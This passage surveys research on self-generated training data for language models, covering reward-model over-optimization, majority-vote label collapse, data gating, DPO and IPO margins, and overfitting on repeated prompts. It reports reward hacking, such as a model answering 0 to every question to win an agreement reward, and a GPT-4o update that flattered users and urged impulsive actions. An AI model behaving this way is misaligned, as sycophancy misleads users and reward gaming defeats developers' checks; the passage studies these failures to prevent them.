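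For Tool-R0, Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the same 1.5B model on four curated datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples. These models averaged 43.6 to 46.1, compared with 47.8 for self-play. But they were trained with supervised fine-tuning, while self-play used reinforcement learning with fresh responses, so self-play's 1.8-point advantage over the best of them cannot be attributed to the prompts. Training on tasks from the untrained proposer gave a score of 41.7, lower than training on any of the curated datasets.

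*SE-BENCH* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared self-written and curated tasks under similar supervised training and found that the self-written tasks taught the model something new, but less than the curated ones. The researchers renamed 268 functions from NumPy, a Python library, so that calculating a mean, for instance, required a function called "kocito". Qwen3-8B could read the documentation while solving the training tasks, but the researchers removed the documentation from the text used to update the model and from the final test. After training on curated tasks, the model solved 39.6% of test problems that required one function and 11.6% of those that required several. After training on tasks it wrote from the documentation, it solved 22.5% and 8.7%.

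*Absolute Zero* and ordinary reinforcement learning on the curated tasks both scored zero on the same test, which suggests that the training method caused the failure rather than the prompts. Yuan and colleagues traced the failure to two standard features of GRPO. Clipping prevented the large changes in probability needed to learn an invented name, and negative advantages seemed to erase new associations before they were secure. Adding either feature back to a working version of the method returned the score to zero.

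New and curated prompts can also complement each other. When Jiang and colleagues took 30% of OPT-Zero's training problems from a curated dataset, accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.3%. Acikgoz and colleagues fine-tuned their self-play models on one of the curated tool datasets, and after three cycles of self-play the combination did better than either method alone.

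## How a self-refreshing dataset can drift

When the policy writes its own training data, each round of training changes the data for the next. This helps if a judge corrects the policy's new mistakes, but it also lets an error in the judging build up. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates responses that open with praise for the user, and each round of training doubles the odds of such an opening. A policy that initially opens 5% of its responses with praise would open 63% of them that way after five rounds.

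A fixed dataset avoids this loop because its examples stay the same whatever the policy does. It can still contain errors from its construction. Olmo 3's preference pairs made the model more likely to give up correct answers. But these errors don't grow, and researchers can look for their source. In a self-refreshing dataset, errors can grow through the judge, the labels the model supplies itself, or the prompts it writes.

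### Over-optimizing a reward model

A reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality *q* plus some error *e*. With π<sub>0</sub> as the starting policy, the formula behind DPO for the best policy under a KL penalty rewards the error as much as the quality:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{e(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

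Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at first. If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one by 0.2 but scores the other accurately, the overrated response becomes about seven times more likely than the other. Overrated responses then make up more of the next batch. In *over-optimization*, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model, as Meta did for its chat characters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges. In each round, the policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, the large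 reward model chose between them, and a much smaller reward model was trained on its choices. PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps to score well with the small model. The researchers measured true quality by the large model's score.

In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed well above that level even when the policy had moved far, though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Every method still showed some over-optimization.

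Retraining the reward model on all the comparisons collected worked better than using only the latest batch, partly because the full collection is four times as large by the last round. When the researchers kept the amount of data constant by sampling from all the rounds, the result was only slightly better than with the latest batch alone. The experiment supports adding new comparisons to the old ones, but it is weaker evidence that old comparisons are worth more than the same number of new ones. Averaging successive reward models helped little at the smallest model size and more at 160 million parameters.

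Results also depended on which policy each round started from, and restarting from the original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable option. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the over-optimization carried over, and policies that over-optimized again in the second round did not recover in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of older and newer weights gave steady improvement but never matched a full restart. A restart discards the over-optimized policy, including anything useful it learned, but keeps the comparisons of its responses, which can be used to correct the previous reward model's errors in the next one. The models were small and the labels simulated, so the size of these effects in a large chatbot is uncertain.

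### User feedback and the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem in a deployed product, caused by an update to GPT-4o that began to reach ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company knew the behaviour was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

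OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The loop ran through users, whose ratings of ChatGPT's responses became a reward that shaped the next version's responses.

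This account is good evidence that judging responses by user approval is risky, but it doesn't isolate the cause of the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The problem appeared within a single update, so the case doesn't show an error compounding over many rounds.

OpenAI's tests before launch had mostly looked good. A small group of users liked the new version, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. The user trials drew on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, much the same kind of evidence that the new reward used, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to pass them.

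A better safeguard is a test whose score does not depend on user approval, such as the one Blank and colleagues used to find sycophancy in Olmo 3. OpenAI has since begun adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

### Labels chosen by majority vote

When no reference answers exist, a model can use its own most common answer as the label, as the solver does in the self-play method R-Zero. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a version that updates the labels with new votes as the policy changes. Voting can be more accurate than a single response. If the policy answers the baker problem with the correct 27 in 60% of its responses and with 6 in the other 40%, a vote among 16 responses selects 27 about 72% of the time, selects 6 about 14% of the time, and ties the rest of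 the time.

If the two percentages are swapped, the vote selects 6 about 72% of the time, and training makes the mistake more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that optimizing this reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

The policy can also reach agreement by giving the same answer regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after 846 training steps on science problems. For one problem, the model correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. For another, it derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed. In both cases it then gave 0 as its final answer, as did every other response in the group, so they all received the full reward.

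*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of majority-vote labels dropped sharply during training for three Qwen models. Labels drawn from both the original questions and rephrased versions stayed accurate for longer. An answer that depends on a question's wording is less likely to win both votes, but if a misconception leads the model to the same wrong answer on both versions, that answer can still become the label.

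Researchers disagree about how far such methods can go. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that rewards based on a model's confidence or agreement among its answers help as long as its confidence matches correctness, but that all such methods eventually collapse, regardless of the training settings. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) analyses when these rewards can replace verification and calls the evidence on label-free training unsettled. Using an external verifier, where one exists, removes the main weakness because the model then gets no reward for agreeing on a wrong answer.

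### Collapse with an external grader

External verification doesn't make the loop stable by itself. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. The model generated its own responses, but the labels came from running its code:

1. The policy writes 16 programs for each problem.
2. A grader runs each program and returns pass or fail.
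3. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, makes the successful programs more likely. Unlike GRPO, it does not compare each reward with the group average.
4. The new policy writes the next programs. After 20 updates, a new *campaign* begins from the last checkpoint, up to a total of ten.

In a single longer diagnostic run without separate campaigns, the 7B model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 updates, then fell to near zero by update 200. In the 20-update campaigns, the 7B model's pass rate peaked at 34% on average and ended at 17%. Some of that gap is due to chance, since the highest of 20 noisy measurements will usually exceed the last one even if nothing has changed, but chance can't plausibly explain the fall from 81% to near zero in the longer run.

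Lin attributes the collapse to the policy narrowing around patterns that had earned rewards and losing broader programming ability. The problems and the grader stayed the same throughout, so the collapse can't be explained by a change of task or by the model labeling its own data.

Early stopping was the most effective intervention for the 7B model with REINFORCE. Each campaign started from the previous campaign's best checkpoint instead of its last. It ran for three more updates than the previous campaign had taken to reach its peak, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 20. The choice of checkpoint mattered in a separate test, where training resumed from update 50 of the long run ended with a pass rate of 81%, while training resumed from update 150 ended at zero.

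The table compares average pass rates (%) at the end of ten campaigns. The campaign memory recorded how earlier campaigns went and could shorten or reject the next one.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| REINFORCE with campaign memory | 9.5 | 13.8 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| GRPO alone | 6.8 | 20.7 |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0 |

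Early stopping nearly doubled the 7B model's final score, but with only three to five runs per method, the confidence intervals overlap. The last row includes one run that looked normal until its final campaign and then fell to zero. GRPO improved the level the policy carried from one campaign to the next, but the drop within each campaign stayed about as large.

Even the 22.2% is below the 25.0% that Lin reports for the 7B model before training, so on this measure early stopping limited the damage but produced no lasting gain. However, when Lin re-evaluated final checkpoints on Python problems of matched difficulty, the 7B model scored 41.5% after five campaigns without any intervention, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3% from the end-of-campaign measurement. The experiments are good evidence that a pass rate can collapse during training, but they don't show clearly whether the loss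 of ability lasts.

### New prompts that repeat old skills

R-Zero penalizes its proposer for questions that resemble others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. The penalty ignores earlier batches, so the proposer can return to old questions. It also compares only wording, so a question about counting the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits looks different from one about vehicles and their wheels, although both need the same equations.

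The R-Diverse paper measured repetition by asking GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of its three closest earlier ones. Over five rounds, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% with R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% with R-Diverse. GPT-4o was told to count questions that use the same core technique as duplicates, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, so the absolute figures are high by design. The collection of earlier questions also grows every round, which makes a close match easier to find and may explain part of R-Zero's rise. The decline under R-Diverse is stronger evidence because it happened despite this growth.

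R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's basic cycle but compares the procedures needed to solve the questions. A code model translates each question into a short Python program, with names such as "apples" replaced by neutral variables, and a second model turns the program into a vector. The proposer then pays a penalty for similarity to stored questions:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,s_{\max} - 0.5\,]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,s_{\text{mean}} - 0.25\,]_+$$

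Here *s*<sub>max</sub> is the similarity to the closest stored question, *s*<sub>mean</sub> is the average similarity to all stored questions, and [ ]<sub>+</sub> turns negative values into zero. The first term discourages near-copies, and the second discourages questions from an area the collection already covers well, even if no single stored question is a close match. Earlier questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that training still covers older skills as the new questions change.

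The table gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

The 4B model lost nearly all its gains from R-Zero, while R-Diverse kept improving it. The 8B model declined much less, and its average across maths and general reasoning was slightly higher after five rounds of R-Zero (39.2) than after three (38.7).

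Removing the memory of earlier questions, including the replay, lowered the 4B model's final score from 52.6 to 49.6. Removing the comparison of procedures lowered it to 50.5, and removing only the replay lowered it to 51.2. The first two versions still finished far above R-Zero's 42.9, so either remedy on its own seems to prevent most of the decline. A five-round run contains only 75 solver updates, too few to show that the remedies prevent drift in long training. R-Zero and R-Diverse also both rely on majority-vote labels, and R-Diverse does not correct wrong ones.

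### Checking tasks before they enter the data

A generated task can also be too poorly defined to teach anything. In their survey, Chen and colleagues attribute the survival of self-play to two controls: *data gating*, which decides what enters the training data, and *reward grounding*, which ties the reward to an external fact. They describe collapse as the default when either fails. The study they cite for this found the two controls less equal in importance than that implies.

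In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a Python function and an input for it, and the solver had to predict the output. A strict gate ran each program twice and admitted it to the data only if it raised no errors and gave the same output both times. With the gate off, any response in a readable format could enter the data.

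The researchers varied the rewards separately from the gate. The solver earned its reward either for matching the program's true output or for agreeing with its other 15 responses. The proposer's reward rose with the solver's error rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment with a simple language of 15 operators in which every valid program returns one integer. The table gives accuracy (%) on test problems. Before training, accuracy was about 14% for Python and 53% for the simple language.

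| Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python: gate on | Python: gate off | Simple language: gate on | Simple language: gate off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71 | 0.2 | 61 | 50 |
| True output | Claimed output | – | 0.6 | – | 58 |
| Agreement | True output | 67 | 0.2 | 63 | 38 |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 67 | 0.7 | 60 | 18 |

With the gate on, every tested combination of rewards remained stable, even though the agreement reward does not use the true output. With the gate off, every Python run collapsed. Checking the solver against the true output did not prevent this, because the data filled up with programs whose output depended on random ordering, number formatting or side effects. In the simple language, which rules out such ambiguity, training on true outputs prevented collapse without the gate, but the solver stayed near its starting score, with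 no clear improvement. The solver trained on agreement still got worse.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability. That holds for their tasks and for runs of up to 700 updates, but probably not in general. The majority-vote collapses on maths and science problems happened even though no proposer was filling the data with broken programs. A gate keeps out badly defined tasks, but it cannot guarantee that the most common answer to a valid task is right.

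They also report that, with the gate off, an agreement-trained solver collapsed faster when the proposer had access to true outputs, possibly because clean tasks made agreement easier. This effect may be specific to the Python task, since in the simple language the solver ended at 38% with that proposer and at 18% with the one that lacked access.

The researchers tested how much bad data the loop could tolerate by admitting a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. They rewarded both roles without access to true outputs. At a share of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its actual accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a share of 20%, but only 0.4% at a share of 40%.

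In another run, the gate was strict for 150 updates and then admitted 5% of failed programs. Accuracy at update 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the gate stayed strict. It's unclear why the same leak did so much more harm when it started later, though differences between runs may be part of the reason.

Late in training, the strict gate admitted fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs to the data, and progress stopped once the solver had used up the stored tasks. Letting through a small share of the tasks the gate would have rejected did not bring in more useful problems. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop. Chen and colleagues say it is still unknown how much outside material a loop needs.

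### KL limits and held-out tests

Limiting the KL divergence from the starting policy is a natural safeguard, since Tang and colleagues' win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved away. But a KL penalty limits only how far the policy moves, and a harmful change can incur a small penalty. Suppose a policy that would originally give 0 as its final answer once in a thousand responses now always does so, with its reasoning unchanged. The KL divergence for that answer is the logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.07. If the change raises the agreement reward from 0.4 to 1, the gain of 0.6 far exceeds the penalty.

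Pu and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.01, but their ungated Python runs still collapsed. Lin tried 0.05 with REINFORCE in three successive campaigns of 50 updates, and the pass rates ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Without a penalty, the campaigns ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each later campaign to an already damaged model. Keeping the reference model at the original weights might have avoided this, but it would not have helped in the first campaign, which collapsed with or without the penalty. These results don't rule out that a stronger penalty or a hard limit would work. Restarting from the original policy, as in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, has better support because it removes the accumulated distance between rounds.

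The training reward can hide a collapse, so developers also need another way to detect one. In Pu and colleagues' ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the solver reached nearly full reward within about 200 updates while its accuracy fell to almost zero. A held-out test avoids this problem if its prompts never enter training and neither the policy nor the judge that supplies the reward produced its reference answers.

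The choice of test tasks also matters. When the gate admitted 40% of failed programs, accuracy on the trained task dropped to 0.4%, but the average over several kinds of task was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. The collapse was obvious once the researchers scored the trained task separately, but the average hid it because it included easier and less closely related tasks.

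## Overfitting to fixed pairs and to repeated prompts

Held-out tests also reveal *overfitting*, in which a policy keeps improving on its training examples but not on new ones. A policy trained by imitation may memorize a stored solution to the baker problem word for word. A policy trained on a stored pair may keep lowering the probability of the rejected answer, 6, long after it has stopped giving that answer. A policy trained many times on the same prompts may settle on one way of solving them, even though it writes a new response each time. Regenerating responses replaces old demonstrations and pairs but leaves the prompts unchanged.

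### DPO's unbounded margin

The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log ρ(*y*<sub>c</sub>) − log ρ(*y*<sub>r</sub>) is the pair's *margin*. The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 50, the loss is about 0.0067, less than 1% of its starting value of 0.69. At that margin, training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by *e*<sup>50</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Raising the margin to 100 would still lower the loss. The updates shrink as the margin grows, but Adam partly offsets this.

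Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to labels that leave no room for disagreement. If judges prefer the chosen response with probability *p*, the margin that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\Delta^*_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 0.1, the best margin is 13.9 when 80% of judges prefer the response, 46 when 99% do, and infinite when all do. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the recorded preference is always unanimous, whatever other judges would have said. Even if three judges each had an 80% chance of preferring the response, they would all choose it 51% of the time. For a unanimous pair, the best policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero however large β is, so a larger β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference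 model, which is what it is meant to do. In a real run, the margin stays finite because training ends and because similar pairs with opposite labels have opposing effects.

A separate reward model has the same problem in theory, since fitting unanimous labels exactly requires infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores moderate and the KL penalty effective. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

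Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the margin a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.1, the target is 5, which means the policy favours the chosen response 148 times more strongly than the reference model does. If the margin grows past 5, the loss rises and training pushes the margin back down.

| Margin Δ | DPO loss | IPO loss |
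|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 225 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 2,025 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 9,025 |

When several judges disagree about a pair, their conflicting labels reduce the best margin, which is 3 at 80% agreement. But with only one label per pair, IPO uses the same target margin for narrow and clear wins. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this pushes the policy too hard on close pairs and too little on clear ones.

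Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems. A finite target also doesn't prevent overfitting in general. When Tang and colleagues used IPO to compare online and offline training, win rates still rose and then fell. IPO limits how far the policy moves on each pair, but the stored pairs can still differ from what the policy now generates.

### Several passes over the same pairs

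In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters with DPO for many epochs on UltraFeedback pairs, using LoRA. They used AlpacaEval 2 to compare each model's responses with the starting model's. For every model, the win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped significantly.

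Stopping at the lowest loss on held-out pairs selected a checkpoint with a lower win rate than the best one. Checkpoints with a higher held-out loss often produced better responses. One likely reason is that a few confident mistakes can dominate the average loss. With β = 0.1, a held-out pair with a margin of −50 has a loss of 5.0, about as much as 750 pairs with a margin of +50 combined. If all margins grow in magnitude, the loss can therefore rise even though the policy ranks as many pairs correctly as before.

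To reduce overfitting, Barla and colleagues split the pairs into two or three parts and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each. During generation, the model uses the lowest probability any adapter gives each token, so a quirk that one adapter learned from its pairs has little effect. The win rate rose and then stayed roughly level. But generation is slower, and splitting the data into too many parts made the results worse.

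Even two epochs can be too many. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared one and two epochs for several versions of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After the second epoch, every version was less accurate on held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a test of how well a model ranks responses. Win rates according to a reward model were mixed, but the highest fell from 61.3% after one epoch to 59.5% after two.

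The right number of epochs also depends on the model. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tested a different preference loss. The win rate of a 135-million-parameter model rose throughout training, from 47.7% after one epoch to 67.3% after five. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 62% to 67% within two epochs, then fell to between 51% and 54% by the fifth.

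More pairs do not necessarily help if they come from the same prompts. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model learned to write sonnets. Training on 325 pairs from 65 prompts gave no improvement over supervised fine-tuning, while training on one pair for each of 65 new prompts gave a very small improvement. Many of the 325 pairs differed only slightly in the rejected text. The differences in score were too small to be strong evidence.

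*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) looked for a better warning sign in 16 DPO runs that trained customer-service agents. One run overfitted so badly that its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01, and another lost skills in airline and retail tasks. The margin between chosen and rejected responses was a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep, because it can be large even when the policy is unlearning correct behaviour. Checking whether the chosen responses had become less likely than under the reference model was more useful. Such a drop is a warning sign but doesn't prove harm, since Tang and colleagues saw the probability of preferred stored responses fall even in online runs that improved the policy.

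### Narrowing on repeated prompts

In reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses during training, so it cannot overfit to stored pairs, but it can still overfit to repeated prompts. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the roughly 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, with eight new responses to each problem per epoch. During the first five epochs, accuracy rose on both the training problems and the held-out Math500 problems. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on Math500 stayed at about 72%.

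The policy also lost some of its variety. To measure this, the researchers used *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* responses to a problem is correct. If each response has a probability *p* of being correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large *k* shows how many problems the policy can solve at all. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems, and another always solves two of them and never the other eight. The second policy has the higher pass@1 (20% against 10%). But with 256 attempts per problem, the first policy will almost certainly solve all ten, while the second will still solve only two.

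To estimate pass@k from *N* responses, of which *c* are correct, researchers calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* of them contains a correct one:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

Chen, Zheng and colleagues sampled 256 responses per problem, so their estimate of pass@256 counts the problems with at least one correct response. A single lucky answer can change the result for a problem, so a change from no correct responses to one is weak evidence of progress. A change from none to five is unlikely to be chance.

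Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder sets of problems, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. However, the starting model's pass@256 was 79.7%, so about half of the total decline happened by epoch 5, while accuracy was improving quickly. Repetition is therefore probably not the only cause of narrowing.

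Another cause is that on-policy training reinforces common correct solutions more often than rare ones. Suppose the policy solves the baker problem by multiplying 3 by 12 in 60% of its responses and by adding 12 three times in 20%. Both methods are correct, but training reinforces multiplication more often because the policy samples it three times as often. After many repetitions of the prompt, the policy may almost never add. This doesn't lower its accuracy on the baker problem, but it does on new problems that only the rarer method can solve.

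The researchers also trained with a variant of REINFORCE that gives correct responses less weight, and compared checkpoints from different epochs. The last row of the table shows their own method, which ignores problems with four or more correct responses out of eight and gives most weight to those with none. All figures are percentages.

| Training | OlympiadBench: pass@1 | Pass@256 | MinervaMath: pass@1 | Pass@256 |
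|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| 10 epochs | 37.3 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 78.3 |
| 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| 20 epochs, focus on hard problems | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

In this experiment, stopping early preserved most of the variety but lowered pass@1 by two to three points. Focusing on hard problems preserved all of the variety and lowered pass@1 by one to two points. A developer whose users see only one answer might reasonably prefer the full 20 epochs.

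The evidence comes from single runs with one 7B model. The model belongs to the Qwen2.5-Math family, which can improve even with random rewards. Every run used the same set of problems, so the study doesn't show whether the same number of updates on new problems would have preserved more variety.

In *RLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained the same model on 17,000 problems with DAPO. The training reward rose for more than 700 updates, but accuracy and pass@32 on AIME 2024 stopped improving after about 140. The policy kept learning to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve others. For some pairs of checkpoints, the earlier one could solve problems that the later one could not, and these made up as much as 35% of the test set.

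Their method uses those differences by collecting correct responses to hard problems from several checkpoints, fine-tuning the run's initial policy on them, and starting another run from the fine-tuned policy. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 31.5% to 34.4% and pass@32 from 48.3% to 55.7%. Older responses were valuable in this case because they contained solutions that the latest policy no longer found.

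### How much repetition reinforcement learning tolerates

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested repetition more directly by keeping the total amount of training constant. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on random subsets of a maths dataset and repeated smaller subsets more often:

$$\text{different problems} \times \text{repetitions} = \text{constant}$$

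With 50,000 problem presentations, for instance, 25 repetitions would allow 2,000 different problems and 100 repetitions would allow 500. The policy generated new responses each time a problem was presented. In this setting, accuracy on 500 held-out problems did not decline significantly with up to 25 repetitions, but the models clearly overfitted at 100.

This finding is compatible with the plateau after five epochs. Chen, Zheng and colleagues asked whether further training on the same problems helps, while Tan and colleagues asked whether an equal amount of training on different problems would help more. Accuracy can level off because the policy has learned what it can from that kind of problem, and then similar new problems would add little. Tan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so they could have missed a loss of variety at 25 repetitions. The order of the problems also differed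 between runs. Each pass went from easy to hard, so a policy trained with 25 repetitions went through that sequence 25 times instead of once.

The most extreme counterexample, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), used a single training problem. Training accuracy levelled off within 100 updates, but test accuracy continued to improve. The policy overfitted only after more than a million responses, at 1,400 updates with one problem and 1,800 with another. Its solutions to the training problem then became long, unintelligible text in several languages with the correct calculation mixed in, but its responses to test problems remained normal and accurate. With a larger set of problems, test accuracy began to fall before training accuracy had levelled off.

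Such results probably reflect what the model already knew more than how much it can learn from one problem. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on a single example worked well only on tasks that suited the model's existing abilities. On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct quickly learned the training example and improved on puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. Existing abilities may also explain Baroian and Berger's surprising result with 32 prompts.

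### When repeated demonstrations help

The strongest evidence in favour of repetition comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained three pretrained models on demonstrations with long written reasoning. They varied the dataset size from 200 to 51,200 examples and the number of epochs from 1 to 256, with at most 51,200 updates per run. The table compares runs of 51,200 updates. The scores are average accuracies on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. *Token accuracy* is the share of tokens in the training responses that match the model's top prediction.

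| Epochs | Examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Token accuracy, Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 84.1 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

All three models were at least twice as accurate after 16 passes through 3,200 examples as after a single pass through 51,200, even though the researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for the single pass. In a further test with Olmo 3, repetition also did less damage to the model's general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, than training on more examples.

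The loss on held-out demonstrations rose substantially as Olmo 3's accuracy improved. This loss was misleading because it measures how well the model predicts the exact words of someone else's solution. A model that puts most of its probability on its own way of reasoning gives low probabilities to other wordings, so its loss rises even if it solves more problems. Held-out loss in DPO has a related weakness because it also measures the probabilities of stored texts, not the quality of what the policy writes.

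Much of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its responses. After one epoch, Olmo 3 completed only 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Its GPQA score after one epoch was 11.5%, less than half the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so unfinished responses must have lowered the score considerably. In another test, training on demonstrations with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. This also suggests that the model was learning how to reason at length and reach an answer, rather than new facts or methods. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the pretrained model already had, but they leave the question open.

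The benefits of repetition have limits. The 4B model's accuracy peaked after eight epochs and had fallen by more than half by epoch 128. The effect of more updates also depended on the quality of the demonstrations. When the number of updates increased from 6,400 to 25,600, the best share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts rose from 55.0% to 66.6% with demonstrations from an 8B model, but fell from 54.0% to 49.5% with demonstrations from a 0.6B model. The longest single pass covered 51,200 examples, far fewer than the more than two million that the Olmo 3 team used for two epochs, so a larger training budget might reduce the advantage of repetition.

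These results don't transfer directly to preference pairs. Imitation raises the probability of one text, and its loss is lowest when the model reproduces that text, whereas the DPO loss on a stored pair never reaches a minimum.

### Sudden overfitting under replay

Overfitting can also begin abruptly. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied small language models with an added memory that stores learned vectors for sequences of two or three tokens. Training and validation loss fell together during the first pass through the data. They separated sharply as soon as the second pass began, and the gap widened again with each new pass. Without the memory, the same model developed only a small gap.

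The researchers attribute most of the extra gap to rare sequences. If the words "petting your" appear once in the training data, followed by "cat", each pass raises the probability of "cat" and lowers that of "dog", although both are plausible. In an ordinary model, training on related sentences can raise "dog" again. The memory gives each sequence its own vector, so the model can fit "petting your" almost independently of other sequences. When the researchers stopped training on the continuations of a random 2% of three-token sequences, the gap for those sequences grew by 0.007 during the second pass, compared with 1.018 in normal training.

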